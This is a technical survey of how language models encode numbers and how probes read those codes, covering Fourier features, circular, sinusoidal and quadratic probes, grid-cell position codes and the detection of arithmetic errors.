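Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found circles in GPT-2-XL, although ordinary addition does not wrap round and so gives less reason to expect them. The model has a single token for each number up to 520, and the Fourier transform of these tokens' embeddings has spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. These are four of the five harmonics of period 10, so they fit a code for the last digit. The embeddings of other pretrained models showed similar patterns.

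The researchers trained GPT-2-XL further on addition problems, on which it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then filtered each layer, changing its output as little as possible while removing either long periods (above about 10.4) or short ones from its effect on the scores for the possible answers. In the table, attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately.

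| Periods removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors suggest a division of labour. Without long periods in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Without short periods in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6. The long periods supply the rough size of the sum and the short ones the exact digit. (A circle combined with a steady rise in size makes a helix, a shape that later work on numbers takes up.)

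Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition from random weights. It developed no spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy, with many answers off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% from random weights but 100% in all five runs when given fixed, pretrained number embeddings. The pretrained embeddings clearly help, but we can't tell whether their periodic part is responsible, because the researchers transferred the whole embedding, including any information about size.

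Their evidence on closed models is weaker. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes in addition, the error was always a multiple of 10. That fits a periodic code, but forgetting to carry a digit would give the same result.

### Spikes without readable classes

*Convergent Evolution* finds that a spike at period T does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder after division by T. The evidence comes from a broad comparison followed by controlled training. The paper's five authors include all four from the GPT-2-XL study.

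The comparison covers transformers such as GPT-2, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. All have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same spikes appear without a model, when the "embedding" of each number is just how often it occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

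For the controlled part, the researchers trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token. For each model they computed the spectrum of the thousand embeddings and trained a linear probe to sort numbers into residue classes, always testing it on numbers left out of its training. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

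κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The table gives κ for period 10, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The LSTM is an older recurrent network.

| Network | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
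|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

The LSTM has more Fourier power at period 10 than the Transformer, yet its κ score is at chance. The Transformer scores 85 in the paper's main comparison and 72 when trained with AdamW, as the LSTM was. The 72 is the fairer comparison, but the gap is still very large. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four changed nothing. Adding residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, raised its κ to 39 at period 10 and 85 at period 2.

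The researchers also kept the Transformer and changed its training text. Every version produced nearly the same spectrum, but the probe scores varied widely.

| Change to the training text | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| No two numbers can influence one another | 45.0 |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
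| Sequences of numbers come from other documents | 28.8 |
| A random draw replaces each number, at the original frequencies | chance |

The last row is the most informative because its text preserves only how common each number is, which is enough to produce the spikes. Readable classes also require information about how numbers co-occur with words and with each other.

In the unchanged Transformer, κ is 85.4 for period 10 but only 63.5 for period 5, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. These values correspond to accuracies of about 87% for the ten-class probe and 71% for the five-class probe. As with odd and even numbers on the circle, an investigator would get a more accurate remainder by working it out from the ten-class probe's answer.

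The problem mostly disappears in larger pretrained models. Across eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, κ for periods 2, 5 and 10 was never below 98. κ for period 7 was close to chance in seven of the eight but reached 84 in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. The researchers also tested numbers of up to six digits, which take two or three tokens, by probing the last token halfway through the layers of seven of the models. The last digit remained readable, with κ of at least 98.

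Training on arithmetic alone gave a different pattern. Transformers that learned to add nine-digit numbers developed spectral spikes and nearly perfect residue classes. Those that learned three-digit addition did not, and their spectra varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. The tokenizer explains this difference well. A nine-digit number takes three tokens, so each token of the answer is a sum that wraps round at 1,000, whereas a three-digit sum fits in one token and never wraps. The periods also depend on the base. Models trained on base-15 addition had readable residue classes for 3, 5 and 15, while those trained on base 16 had none. The researchers attribute this to 15 having coprime factors, 3 and 5, whereas 16 cannot be split this way. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it includes only one base without such a split.

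*Convergent Evolution* criticises earlier studies, including those on modular addition and GPT-2-XL, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The warning about this inference is right, but it is less damaging to those two studies, because the output layer of the modular-addition network visibly takes weighted sums of the waves, and GPT-2-XL scores 98 or more on the new paper's probes for periods 2, 5 and 10.

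### Why power is not enough

The paper explains the gap with a theorem. For a period T that divides N, sort the numbers into T residue classes and average the embeddings in each. Let Φ_T be the total power at the harmonics 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. Then

Φ_T / N = the variance of the class averages around the overall average

The variance inside the classes equals the power at all the other frequencies above zero, again divided by N. The reason is that averaging over a class cancels every wave except the harmonics. The theorem has two parts:

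- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n by its remainder above chance.
- For any T, however large a power one asks for and however small a margin ε, there are embeddings whose Φ_T exceeds that power while no linear classifier is right more than 1/T + ε of the time.

When the power is zero, all classes have the same average, so a logistic regression fitted to the data performs at chance. A different linear boundary can still do better, as one did for odd and even numbers on the circle of period 10, where Φ₂ is 0.

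The second part is easiest to see in an example that follows the paper's own construction. Take N = 100 and T = 10. Write r for the last digit of n and m for the tens digit, and let the embedding be a single number,

e(n) = A·r + B·m

The average for last digit r is A·r + 4.5B. Changing B shifts all ten averages equally, so it doesn't change their variance. That variance is 8.25A², where 8.25 is the variance of the digits 0 to 9. With A = 1, the power at the harmonics is 100 × 8.25 = 825 for any value of B.

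With B = 0.05, the numbers that end in r lie between r and r + 0.45, and the next class starts at r + 1. A linear probe with the scores

s_k = k·e − k²/2 − 0.225k

puts its borders in the gaps and classifies all hundred numbers correctly.

With B = 1, the embedding is the sum of the two digits. Numbers with the same sum all end in different digits, as 19, 28, 37 and so on up to 91 do for the sum 10. A probe assigns the same digit to every number with the same sum, so it classifies at most one number correctly for each of the 19 possible sums, or 19 of the hundred numbers.

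This limit applies to every probe, linear or not, because the sum has lost most of the information about the last digit. Small changes to the example help distinguish lost information from information in a code that a linear probe cannot read. All five embeddings below have a power of 825 at the harmonics. The second column compares that power with the power expected from the neighbouring frequencies.

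| Embedding of n | Harmonics relative to neighbours | Best linear probe | Best probe of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| r + 0.05m | 40,000 times | 100% | 100% |
| r + m | 100 times | 19% | 19% |
| r + 1.01m | 98 times | at most 28% | 100% |
| r + 10m, which is n itself | equal | 19% | 100% |
| r and m as two coordinates | 100 times | 100% | 100% |

With B = 1.01, the Fourier spectrum has a large spike, and all hundred embeddings differ, so they determine the last digit. But a linear probe still cannot recover it, because the probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one per class, and the digits are too mixed along the line for that to separate them.

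The fourth row shows that the theorem differs from the paper's description of it. The paper defines a spike as a visible peak over neighbouring frequencies, but the theorem is about power at the harmonics, which the plain number n has without any peak. When T is 10, the proof uses values of B above 9A, where the harmonics exceed their neighbours by a factor of at most 1.23, too little to call a spike. The conclusion still holds because the third row has a real spike.

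The second and last rows have the same power at every frequency above zero and differ only in the direction of the variation within each class. In the last row, this variation has its own coordinate, so the probe can ignore it. In the second row, it lies along the same line as the signal. A power spectrum can't distinguish the two cases because it is summed over the coordinates.

A better guide is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along the direction that maximizes it. With a single coordinate, this ratio is (A/B)², which is 400 for B = 0.05 and 1 for B = 1. In the LSTM it was about a hundred times smaller than in the Transformer, despite the LSTM's greater power at period 10. The LSTM's within-class variation was also about 8,600 times larger in some directions than in others. Residual connections reduced that figure to about 1,000.

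The LSTM result does not quite match the theorem, which concerns whether a suitable set of flat borders exists at all. The trained models have embeddings of 1,024 coordinates for only 1,000 numbers, and with more coordinates than points a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels. In the LSTM, borders fitted to nine tenths of the numbers failed to generalise to the rest. The investigator cannot fix this with more data, because there are no more single-token numbers.

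The LSTM's score also does not establish that it has a transformed code. The researchers note that the spectrum of its embeddings closely resembles the spectrum of raw number frequencies (how often each number appears in text), and suggest that the embeddings record little else about numbers. If so, the embeddings lack most of the information about the last digit, and the spike reflects how often people write round numbers.

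The paper includes one comparison meant to connect readable classes with performance. The ordinary Transformer learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But the random draws removed all the information the text carried about numbers except their frequency, so the faster learning could have many causes besides the geometry of the classes.

### Position codes that repeat in space

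The brain has a periodic code for location. Grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal is at one of the points of a hexagonal lattice. Cells in the same group, called a module, share a lattice, but each cell's copy is shifted by a different amount. The size of the lattice differs between modules.

A single module has the same limitation as the circle of period 10. Two places one lattice step apart produce identical activity, so the activity doesn't determine the animal's absolute position, but it can still be used to track movement. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* (2025) uses the fact that a module's activity lies on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The method follows the activity continuously over this surface to reconstruct the animal's path, without training a decoder.

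Several grid-cell modules together can determine a position, much as remainders for different periods can determine a number. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that reading this combined code requires nonlinearity. Each cell is active at many places, so recognising one place means detecting a particular combination of cells, which they say a linear decoder cannot do.

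Whether a linear probe can read position from a periodic code depends on the probe's target. Take a track with 15 positions and two modules, one repeating every 3 positions and the other every 5. Each module has one cell per phase, so there are eight cells, and exactly two are active at any position. A linear classifier can treat the positions as 15 classes and score each by adding up the two cells that are active there. The right position scores 2 and every other position scores at most 1, so the highest score always identifies the position. But a linear regression for the position as a number from 0 to 14 has an R² of only 1/7, or about 0.14. A linear probe therefore fails on this code when its weighted sum has to equal the coordinate, or has to equal 1 at one place and 0 elsewhere, but it works as a classifier because the right score only has to be the highest.

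Artificial networks have been used with both readouts. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) decodes position by comparing the current activation with a stored code for every location and picking the best match, which is the same kind of operation as the 15-class probe. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) instead trained a network of 100 units to output its x and y coordinates as weighted sums of those units. Some units developed grid-like responses with only a few repeats across the arena, while others responded to walls or had no regular pattern. Because the network was trained to produce its coordinates this way, a linear coordinate probe must work on it. Finding grid-like units is therefore not a reason to expect such a probe to fail on the whole population.

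No published experiment seems to show a linear coordinate probe failing on a grid-like code, although the neuroscience literature is large enough that one may exist. Related work on recorded neurons doesn't settle the question. *A Topological Deep Learning Framework for Neural Spike Decoding* (2022) predicts a rat's x and y coordinates from 482 cells in three modules, but it uses a neural network as the decoder, and the success of a flexible decoder doesn't show that a linear one would fail. A more direct test could use the transformer in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021), which learned to predict its next observation while moving through a space. The part of the transformer that tracks position developed grid-like and band-like codes. Its task didn't require coordinates to be weighted sums of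 activations, so a linear coordinate probe could fail there. A classifier that treats each place as a separate class, trained on the same activations, would show whether they still encoded position.

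## Probes built for periodic codes

A Fourier spike suggests which period to look for, but *Convergent Evolution* found that it does not guarantee that a probe can read the values. An investigator can check this by training a probe for that period and testing it on held-out inputs. The simplest probe reads one circle, and more elaborate ones combine many periods.

### The circular probe

A circular probe predicts a point on a circle instead of a number. For a value n and a period T, the target is

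c_T(n) = (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

The investigator fits a linear map P, which turns an activation h into two numbers, by minimising the squared distance to the target:

Σ ‖P h(n) − c_T(n)‖²

To decode a new activation, the probe computes P h and picks the value whose point on the circle is closest in angle to the result. Training adjusts only the weights in P. The investigator specifies the period, the order of the values around the circle, and their even spacing.

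The probe is linear in the activations up to the matching step. Picking the nearest angle is the same as giving each candidate k the score

s_k = c_T(k) · P h

and taking the highest. Each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. A circular probe for a digit is therefore a ten-class linear probe whose ten weight vectors have to form a ring. It has a fifth as many weights to fit, but it cannot read anything that an unrestricted ten-class linear probe could not. Its advantage over a linear regression for the digit comes from the form of the target.

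It also shares the limits of linear probes. With period 2, it would find nothing on the ten-point circle from the first example, because a linear map cannot turn a wave of one period into a wave of another.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models the numbers from 1 to 2,000, took the activation at each number's last token, and trained a separate probe for each digit, holding out 200 numbers for testing. They repeated this in other bases. In every base, they counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives averages over all layers from the third onwards.

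| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 2 and 4 | 16% | 13% |
| 3, 6 to 9, 11 to 14 | 5–8% | 2–12% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% |

The scoring rule penalises bases that need many digits. A number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2, so a score of 16% could mean each probe was right about 85% of the time. But this can't explain why base 10 scores highest, since base 14 needs only three digits and still fails.

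In base 2,000 the whole number is a single digit, and neighbouring numbers are 0.18 degrees apart on the circle, so an error of one degree would shift the answer by five or six. The score of zero therefore rules out an exact reading from one large circle, but the activations could still encode the number's rough size.

At least two other codes would also produce the high scores in base 10, so the scores do not prove that the models store a circle for each digit. One code gives each digit its own direction, as in the ten-coordinate code that also produced a Fourier spike. A linear map can send ten independent directions to any ten points, including points on a circle. The other code is a smooth circle of period 100, on which the numbers 30 through 39 occupy different positions. A linear map fitted to the tens digit would rotate this circle by about 16 degrees. Every number would then lie closer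 to the point for its own tens digit than to any other digit's point, so without noise the probe would make no errors.

Levy and Geva also plotted Llama's activations along the two directions of greatest variance, a method that uses no target. The numbers ran clockwise along two arcs, which is some evidence against ten unrelated directions but does not distinguish digit circles from smooth ones. One test would be to check which numbers the probe assigns the wrong tens digit. On a smooth circle, the errors should cluster on numbers that end in 0 or 9, since these lie nearest the border with a neighboring tens digit.

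The two researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions. With the prompt "375+0=", they reversed the activation along the two directions for the tens digit, which should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The digit directions clearly influence the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also stores the number in some other way, or had passed it on before the edit.

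### Decoding a number from several circles

A circle of period 10 gives only the last digit, so reading a whole number takes several periods. Suppose the number is 37 and linear maps have recovered its points on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The decoder compares them with the points for every candidate m from 0 to 99 and adds up the agreement:

S(m) = Σ c_T(37) · c_T(m) = Σ cos(2π(37 − m)/T)

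The sum runs over the four periods.

| Candidate m | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 39 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 38 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The correct answer, 37, scores highest, but 27 scores almost as high, while 38 scores much lower. Numbers that end in 7 share the same points on the three smaller circles, so they differ only on the circle of period 100. An error of more than 18 degrees on that circle turns 37 into 27 or 47. If every coordinate has equally strong random noise, it takes about four times as much noise to confuse 37 with 38 as with 27, so as noise increases, the decoder will make errors of ten long before errors of one.

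Language models make errors of this kind. When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, though mistakes in carrying could also cause that. Their other test involved no addition. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, and it was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If it compared positions on a line, 121 and 221 should have been much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

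Adding circles with periods 20 and 50 widens the margin, as extra circles did in the modular-addition network. The number 37 then scores 6, and no other number below 100 scores more than 3.5. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found all six periods in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sums such as "8+5=" and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token to predict the sine and cosine of the answer for every period from 1 to 150.

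### The sinusoidal probe

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that learns how to do this matching. It reads token embeddings in models that have one token for each number from 0 to 999. For every candidate m, a fixed table supplies a list t_m of sines and cosines of m at many frequencies. With x as the embedding, the score of m is

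s_m = (W_out t_m) · (W_in x)

W_in compresses the embedding to 100 numbers, and W_out turns the table's entry for m into another 100. The probe compares the two sets to score each m and predicts the one with the highest score. In the 37 example, W_in would recover the points on the circles and W_out would select the four periods from the table.

For a given m, W_out t_m is a constant vector, so the score is again a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Kadlčík and colleagues also describe the probe as a linear classifier.

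The sinusoidal probe needs the table because a model has only one embedding for each number. An ordinary probe with a thousand classes would learn separate weights for each class, so if 42 were missing from the training data, it would have no example from which to learn the weights for 42. The sinusoidal probe can compute those weights from the table. If it then identifies 42 correctly, the embedding of 42 must fit a pattern that the other numbers share.

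W_out can mix waves freely, so the probe may learn patterns that look nothing like a sine. In a follow-up, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, replaced the table with individual waves:

s_m = Σ_j a_j · sin(φ_j + f_j m) · (W_in x)_j

Each output of W_in now has a single wave, and training sets its amplitude a_j, phase φ_j and frequency f_j.

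| Probe | Learned | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | the map to a plane | one period, even spacing |
| Sinusoidal, with a fixed table | W_in and W_out | the waves in the table |
| Sinusoidal, with learned waves | W_in and each wave's amplitude, phase and frequency | one sine wave for each output of W_in |

### The dispute over linear number codes

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits and trained ridge regressions to predict log₂ of each number from the activations. R² was high in every layer. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage, which they took as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly linear.

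They also reported that, in every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. They suggested that the model might either use a stronger nonlinear code or represent numbers imprecisely.

Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes on embeddings from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 model families:

- a linear regression, a · x + b, rounded to the nearest whole number
- a logarithmic version, exp(a · x + b) − 1, also rounded
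- the sinusoidal probe with a fixed table
- the same probe with the binary digits of m in the table instead of waves

The researchers split the thousand numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the others. Each probe had to choose among all the numbers, including those left out of its training. The sinusoidal probe consistently did best and was nearly perfect on almost every model. The binary probe is a useful comparison because it differs only in its table. The researchers also ran the probes on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Accuracy fell to 0, so the probe could not produce the right answers without an orderly relation between numbers and embeddings.

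They presented this as contradicting Zhu and colleagues' claim of a linear code, but most of the conflict comes from the probes having different targets. Zhu and colleagues' probe had to predict a number's rough size on a logarithmic scale. If numbers of each length are equally common, log₂ has a standard deviation of about 8.6 over their range. A regression with an R² of 0.999 would then have a typical error of about 0.27 in log₂, or roughly 20% of the number. To put half of its predictions within 1%, it would need an R² of about 0.999994.

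The choice of target also explains why the MLP probe did not help. Adding one to a ten-digit number changes its logarithm by about a billionth or less, so a probe that minimises squared error on the logarithm gains almost nothing by reading the last digits, however flexible it is. The comparison is good evidence that rough size is linearly readable, but it could not have revealed a periodic code for the exact digits.

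A model can have both codes at once, for example if its numbers lie on a helix. The two studies also probed different things, since Zhu and colleagues used activations for long numbers and Kadlčík and colleagues used the embeddings of single tokens. There is some evidence of both codes in the activations of Mistral 7B, where Zhu and colleagues' regression recovered rough size and Levy and Geva's circular probes recovered the exact digits of numbers up to 2,000.

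Interventions show a similar division. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations along their probe's direction, the answer became larger in up to 73% of cases. Levy and Geva adapted this method to target a specific number in Llama 3 8B, and it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### A failure and a repair

The sinusoidal probe clearly failed on only one model, OLMo 2 32B. The model's embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet it was wrong on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so it must distinguish the numbers well enough to calculate with them. Its embeddings may use another code, or its later layers may build a more regular one. Like a linear regression, a probe designed for periodic codes can therefore miss a property when its assumptions don't match the code.

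The probe also misread four numbers in Llama 3 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted the four embeddings until they fitted the pattern better. The model's error rate then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. The researchers call the scale of this experiment anecdotal. Still, the model originally made more errors when adding the numbers that the probe misread, since its error rate on additions in general was only 2.6%.

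A broader analysis is less convincing because its result could partly reflect chance. Kadlčík and colleagues found that in some OLMo models, up to about 40% of mistakes involved a number that the probe had misread. But if a probe misread a fifth of all numbers, 36% of randomly chosen pairs would include at least one misread number.

### Numbers in running text

All these experiments used isolated numbers or simple arithmetic prompts. Štefánik and colleagues took numbers from ordinary text, including recipes, medical codes, dated legal documents and word problems. They trained probes on every layer of six models and tested them on numbers left out of training. Both sinusoidal probes were right more than 80% of the time in all but two cases, and more than 90% in most. The weaker results came mainly from the first and last layers.

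In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. A low score on new material may therefore mean only that the probe's training set was too narrow.

The researchers tested how much of a multi-token number they could read from its last token's activation. Llama 3, for example, splits 482915736 into 482, 915 and 736. Their probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. TunedLens, a general tool that translates intermediate activations into likely output tokens, recovered earlier number tokens at most about half the time and only up to two tokens back. An investigator who used only TunedLens would have greatly underestimated how much of the number the activation held.

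The follow-up's title calls these representations universal. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the researchers excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, such as OLMo 2 32B.

They also applied the probe to weekdays and months, holding out one at a time. This is a harder test of a circle than Levy and Geva's, because the probe has to place a value for which it had no training examples. At its best, it got six of seven weekdays and eleven of twelve months right in every model. It always missed the first item in the list, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the list, it missed Sunday or December instead. The model's activations were the same in both cases, so the fault lay in the probe, which apparently cannot handle the value zero.

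### When the expected period is the wrong one

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. A model might therefore answer "What is six months after August?" by moving six steps around a circle of twelve. Feucht and colleagues later tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this.

Their interventions located the main calculation at layer 18, on the last token of the question. A circular probe for the answer's month did not work reliably there, only from about layers 22 to 25. The probe had found the circle for August at the word "August" in every layer, so the method itself worked. However, the search covered only the five directions in which the activations varied most.

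The probes trained on ordinary addition explained the gap. Applied to the month questions at layer 18, they showed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. August is the eighth month, and the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 in the same form that it uses for plain sums. Later layers convert 14 into February. The same pattern held for weekdays and hours. (The researchers also changed the answers by editing these circles.)

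Layer 18 encoded the information that determined the answer as a sum rather than a month. Feucht and colleagues found it because they had trained probes for 150 periods, not just the calendar's 12-month period. Each additional period requires only two more linear regressions. With so many attempts, however, some can succeed by chance, so investigators should confirm the best periods on new data, as Feucht and colleagues did by moving from addition to calendar questions.

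### Detecting arithmetic errors

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used circular probes to predict when a model would get a sum wrong. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model that writes numbers one digit at a time, 800 additions of three-digit numbers, and it got about half wrong. They probed the activation at the equals sign for the first digit of the answer, the digit where most of the errors occurred.

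The main comparison separates the effect of the target's form from that of the probe's flexibility. A linear regression that predicted the digit as a single number did poorly in every layer. A circular probe, a ten-class linear probe and an MLP probe all reached about 92% in the last layers. The ten-class probe is as linear as the regression, so its result shows that a linear probe can read the digit. Comparing only the regression with the MLP probe would have suggested that none could.

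Sun and colleagues see the circular probe's success as support for a circular code. This is less certain because the ten-class probe, which assumes no circle, scored equally well. Sun and colleagues also trained their circular probe differently from Levy and Geva, by comparing the decoded digit with the true one instead of comparing points on the circle. A prediction just short of 10 therefore counts as far from 0, although the two are close on the circle, like longitudes on either side of 180 degrees. This did no harm here because the first digit of a sum is never 0.

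The same types of probe could predict the correct digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model's own answer was often wrong. To test whether this was because the probes had learned to add, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two input numbers. These were right 88% to 100% of the time, yet probes for the sum did poorly in the early layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the inputs were readable. Probes in later layers could still be doing part of the addition, and the researchers conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

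To detect errors, they trained one probe to predict the model's digit and another to predict the correct one, and flagged the sum as wrong if the two disagreed. This and several similar detectors were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then applied the detectors, without further training, to steps in word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model had to write each step as an equation, and the detectors' accuracy reached about 85%.

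In a final experiment, a detector based on an MLP probe flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. The researchers then asked the model to redo each flagged step. The best prompts corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

These figures come from data in which about half of the answers were wrong. Suppose instead that a model makes mistakes in 2% of steps and the detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect steps. It would then raise more than five false alarms for every real error it caught.

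## Reading codes based on distance, magnitude or products

Circular and sinusoidal probes compute every score as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. They therefore fail when a property depends on how far the activation lies from a centre, or on the product of two signals. The simplest probe that can read such codes also uses the squares and pairwise products of those coordinates.

### The quadratic probe

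A *quadratic probe* gives an activation x the score

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

The last two terms are an ordinary linear probe. A is a symmetric table with a weight for every pair of coordinates, and xᵀAx is the sum of A_ij · x_i · x_j over all pairs. To fit the probe, an investigator adds the squares and products of the coordinates to the original list and runs a linear or logistic regression on the result. With 64 coordinates the probe has 2,145 weights, and with the 4,096 coordinates of the smallest Llama-2 model it has about 8.4 million. A probe that large can learn a great deal on its own, a risk that control tasks measure.

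The fitted table A also describes the shape of the code. Any symmetric table has d perpendicular directions q₁ to q_d of length 1, its *eigenvectors*, and a number λ_i for each, its *eigenvalue*, such that

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + … + λ_d(q_d·x)²

The probe thus measures the activation along each direction, squares the results and adds them up with the eigenvalues as weights.

| Eigenvalues of A | Border between "yes" and "no" | Code it suggests |
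|---|---|---|
| All near zero | a flat plane | linear |
| All of one sign and similar size | a closed surface, like a ball | distance from a centre |
| One far larger than the rest | two parallel planes | magnitude along one axis |
| One positive and one negative, equally large | a hyperbola or two crossing lines | product of two signals |

The last row follows from the identity ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², which gives the product ab the eigenvalues ½ and −½.

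Rescaling the coordinates changes the sizes of the eigenvalues of A, but not how many are positive or negative. The eigenvalues can also be ambiguous. The product ab has eigenvalues ½ and −½, but if a and b only take the values +1 and −1, it also equals ½(a + b)² − 1, which has eigenvalues 1 and 0. A product code and a magnitude code along the diagonal are therefore identical on those four points, and the fitted A may have either pair of eigenvalues. A penalty on large weights favours ½ and −½.

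### A puzzle network with one nonlinear feature

*Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (BlueDot, 2026) provides a small case in which the whole search succeeded. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a five-layer network to answer eight yes-or-no questions about a short text, such as whether it mentions a food, names a country or contains a question. The network's input is 384 numbers that a standard language model computes from the text. BlueDot told participants that after one layer, where the activation has 64 coordinates, seven features were linear and one was not, and asked them to find the nonlinear one and explain its code.

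The scores below are *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear and MLP probes both scored at least 0.995 on the seven features other than country.

| Probe for "country" | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.487 |
| Length of the activation (shorter means "yes") | 0.79 |
| Quadratic, on the 2 directions of greatest variance | 0.86 |
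| Quadratic, on the 8 directions of greatest variance | 0.973 |
| MLP | 0.987 |

Othello-GPT is a reason to suspect the choice of target first. A disc's colour was a combination of two other features, and country might have been one too. Combining each pair of the other seven features by "and", "or" and "exactly one of the two" gave 63 candidates. The best candidate agreed with country on 51.2% of texts, so none of these simple changes of target would help.

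Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was right 49.5% of the time. This is consistent with the linear probe's failure, because the two averages nearly coincide. Classifying by the length of the activation worked better, which suggested a code based on distance in which some directions matter more than others. In the quadratic probe on eight directions, one eigenvalue, −8.47, had more than three times the magnitude of any other. A large negative eigenvalue lowers the score of any text that lies far out along its eigenvector in either direction, so the probe's score depended mostly on how close the activation was to the middle of that one axis. The position along that axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

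The axis was close to one that the network already used, with a cosine of 0.87 to the weight vector of the linear probe for food. The square of the food probe's output predicted country with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than the quadratic probe on eight directions. A simplified version with four positions t along the food axis shows how both food and country can be read from one number.

| The text mentions | t | t² |
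|---|---|---|
| Food but no country | 3 | 9 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| A country but no food | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The sign of t gives food, and a threshold on t² gives country. Texts with and without a country both have an average t of zero, so t does not help a linear probe detect country. Food and country were also statistically independent in the data, with all four combinations about equally common, so the network was not relying on a correlation between them.

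A probe that first reduced the activation to one number predicted country with 94.7% accuracy. A probe that kept two numbers reached 97.3%, as good as a probe on all 64 coordinates. In the plane of those two numbers, the direction from the centre gives both food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy, and the distance from the centre gives country. The food axis is a cross-section of this target-shaped pattern.

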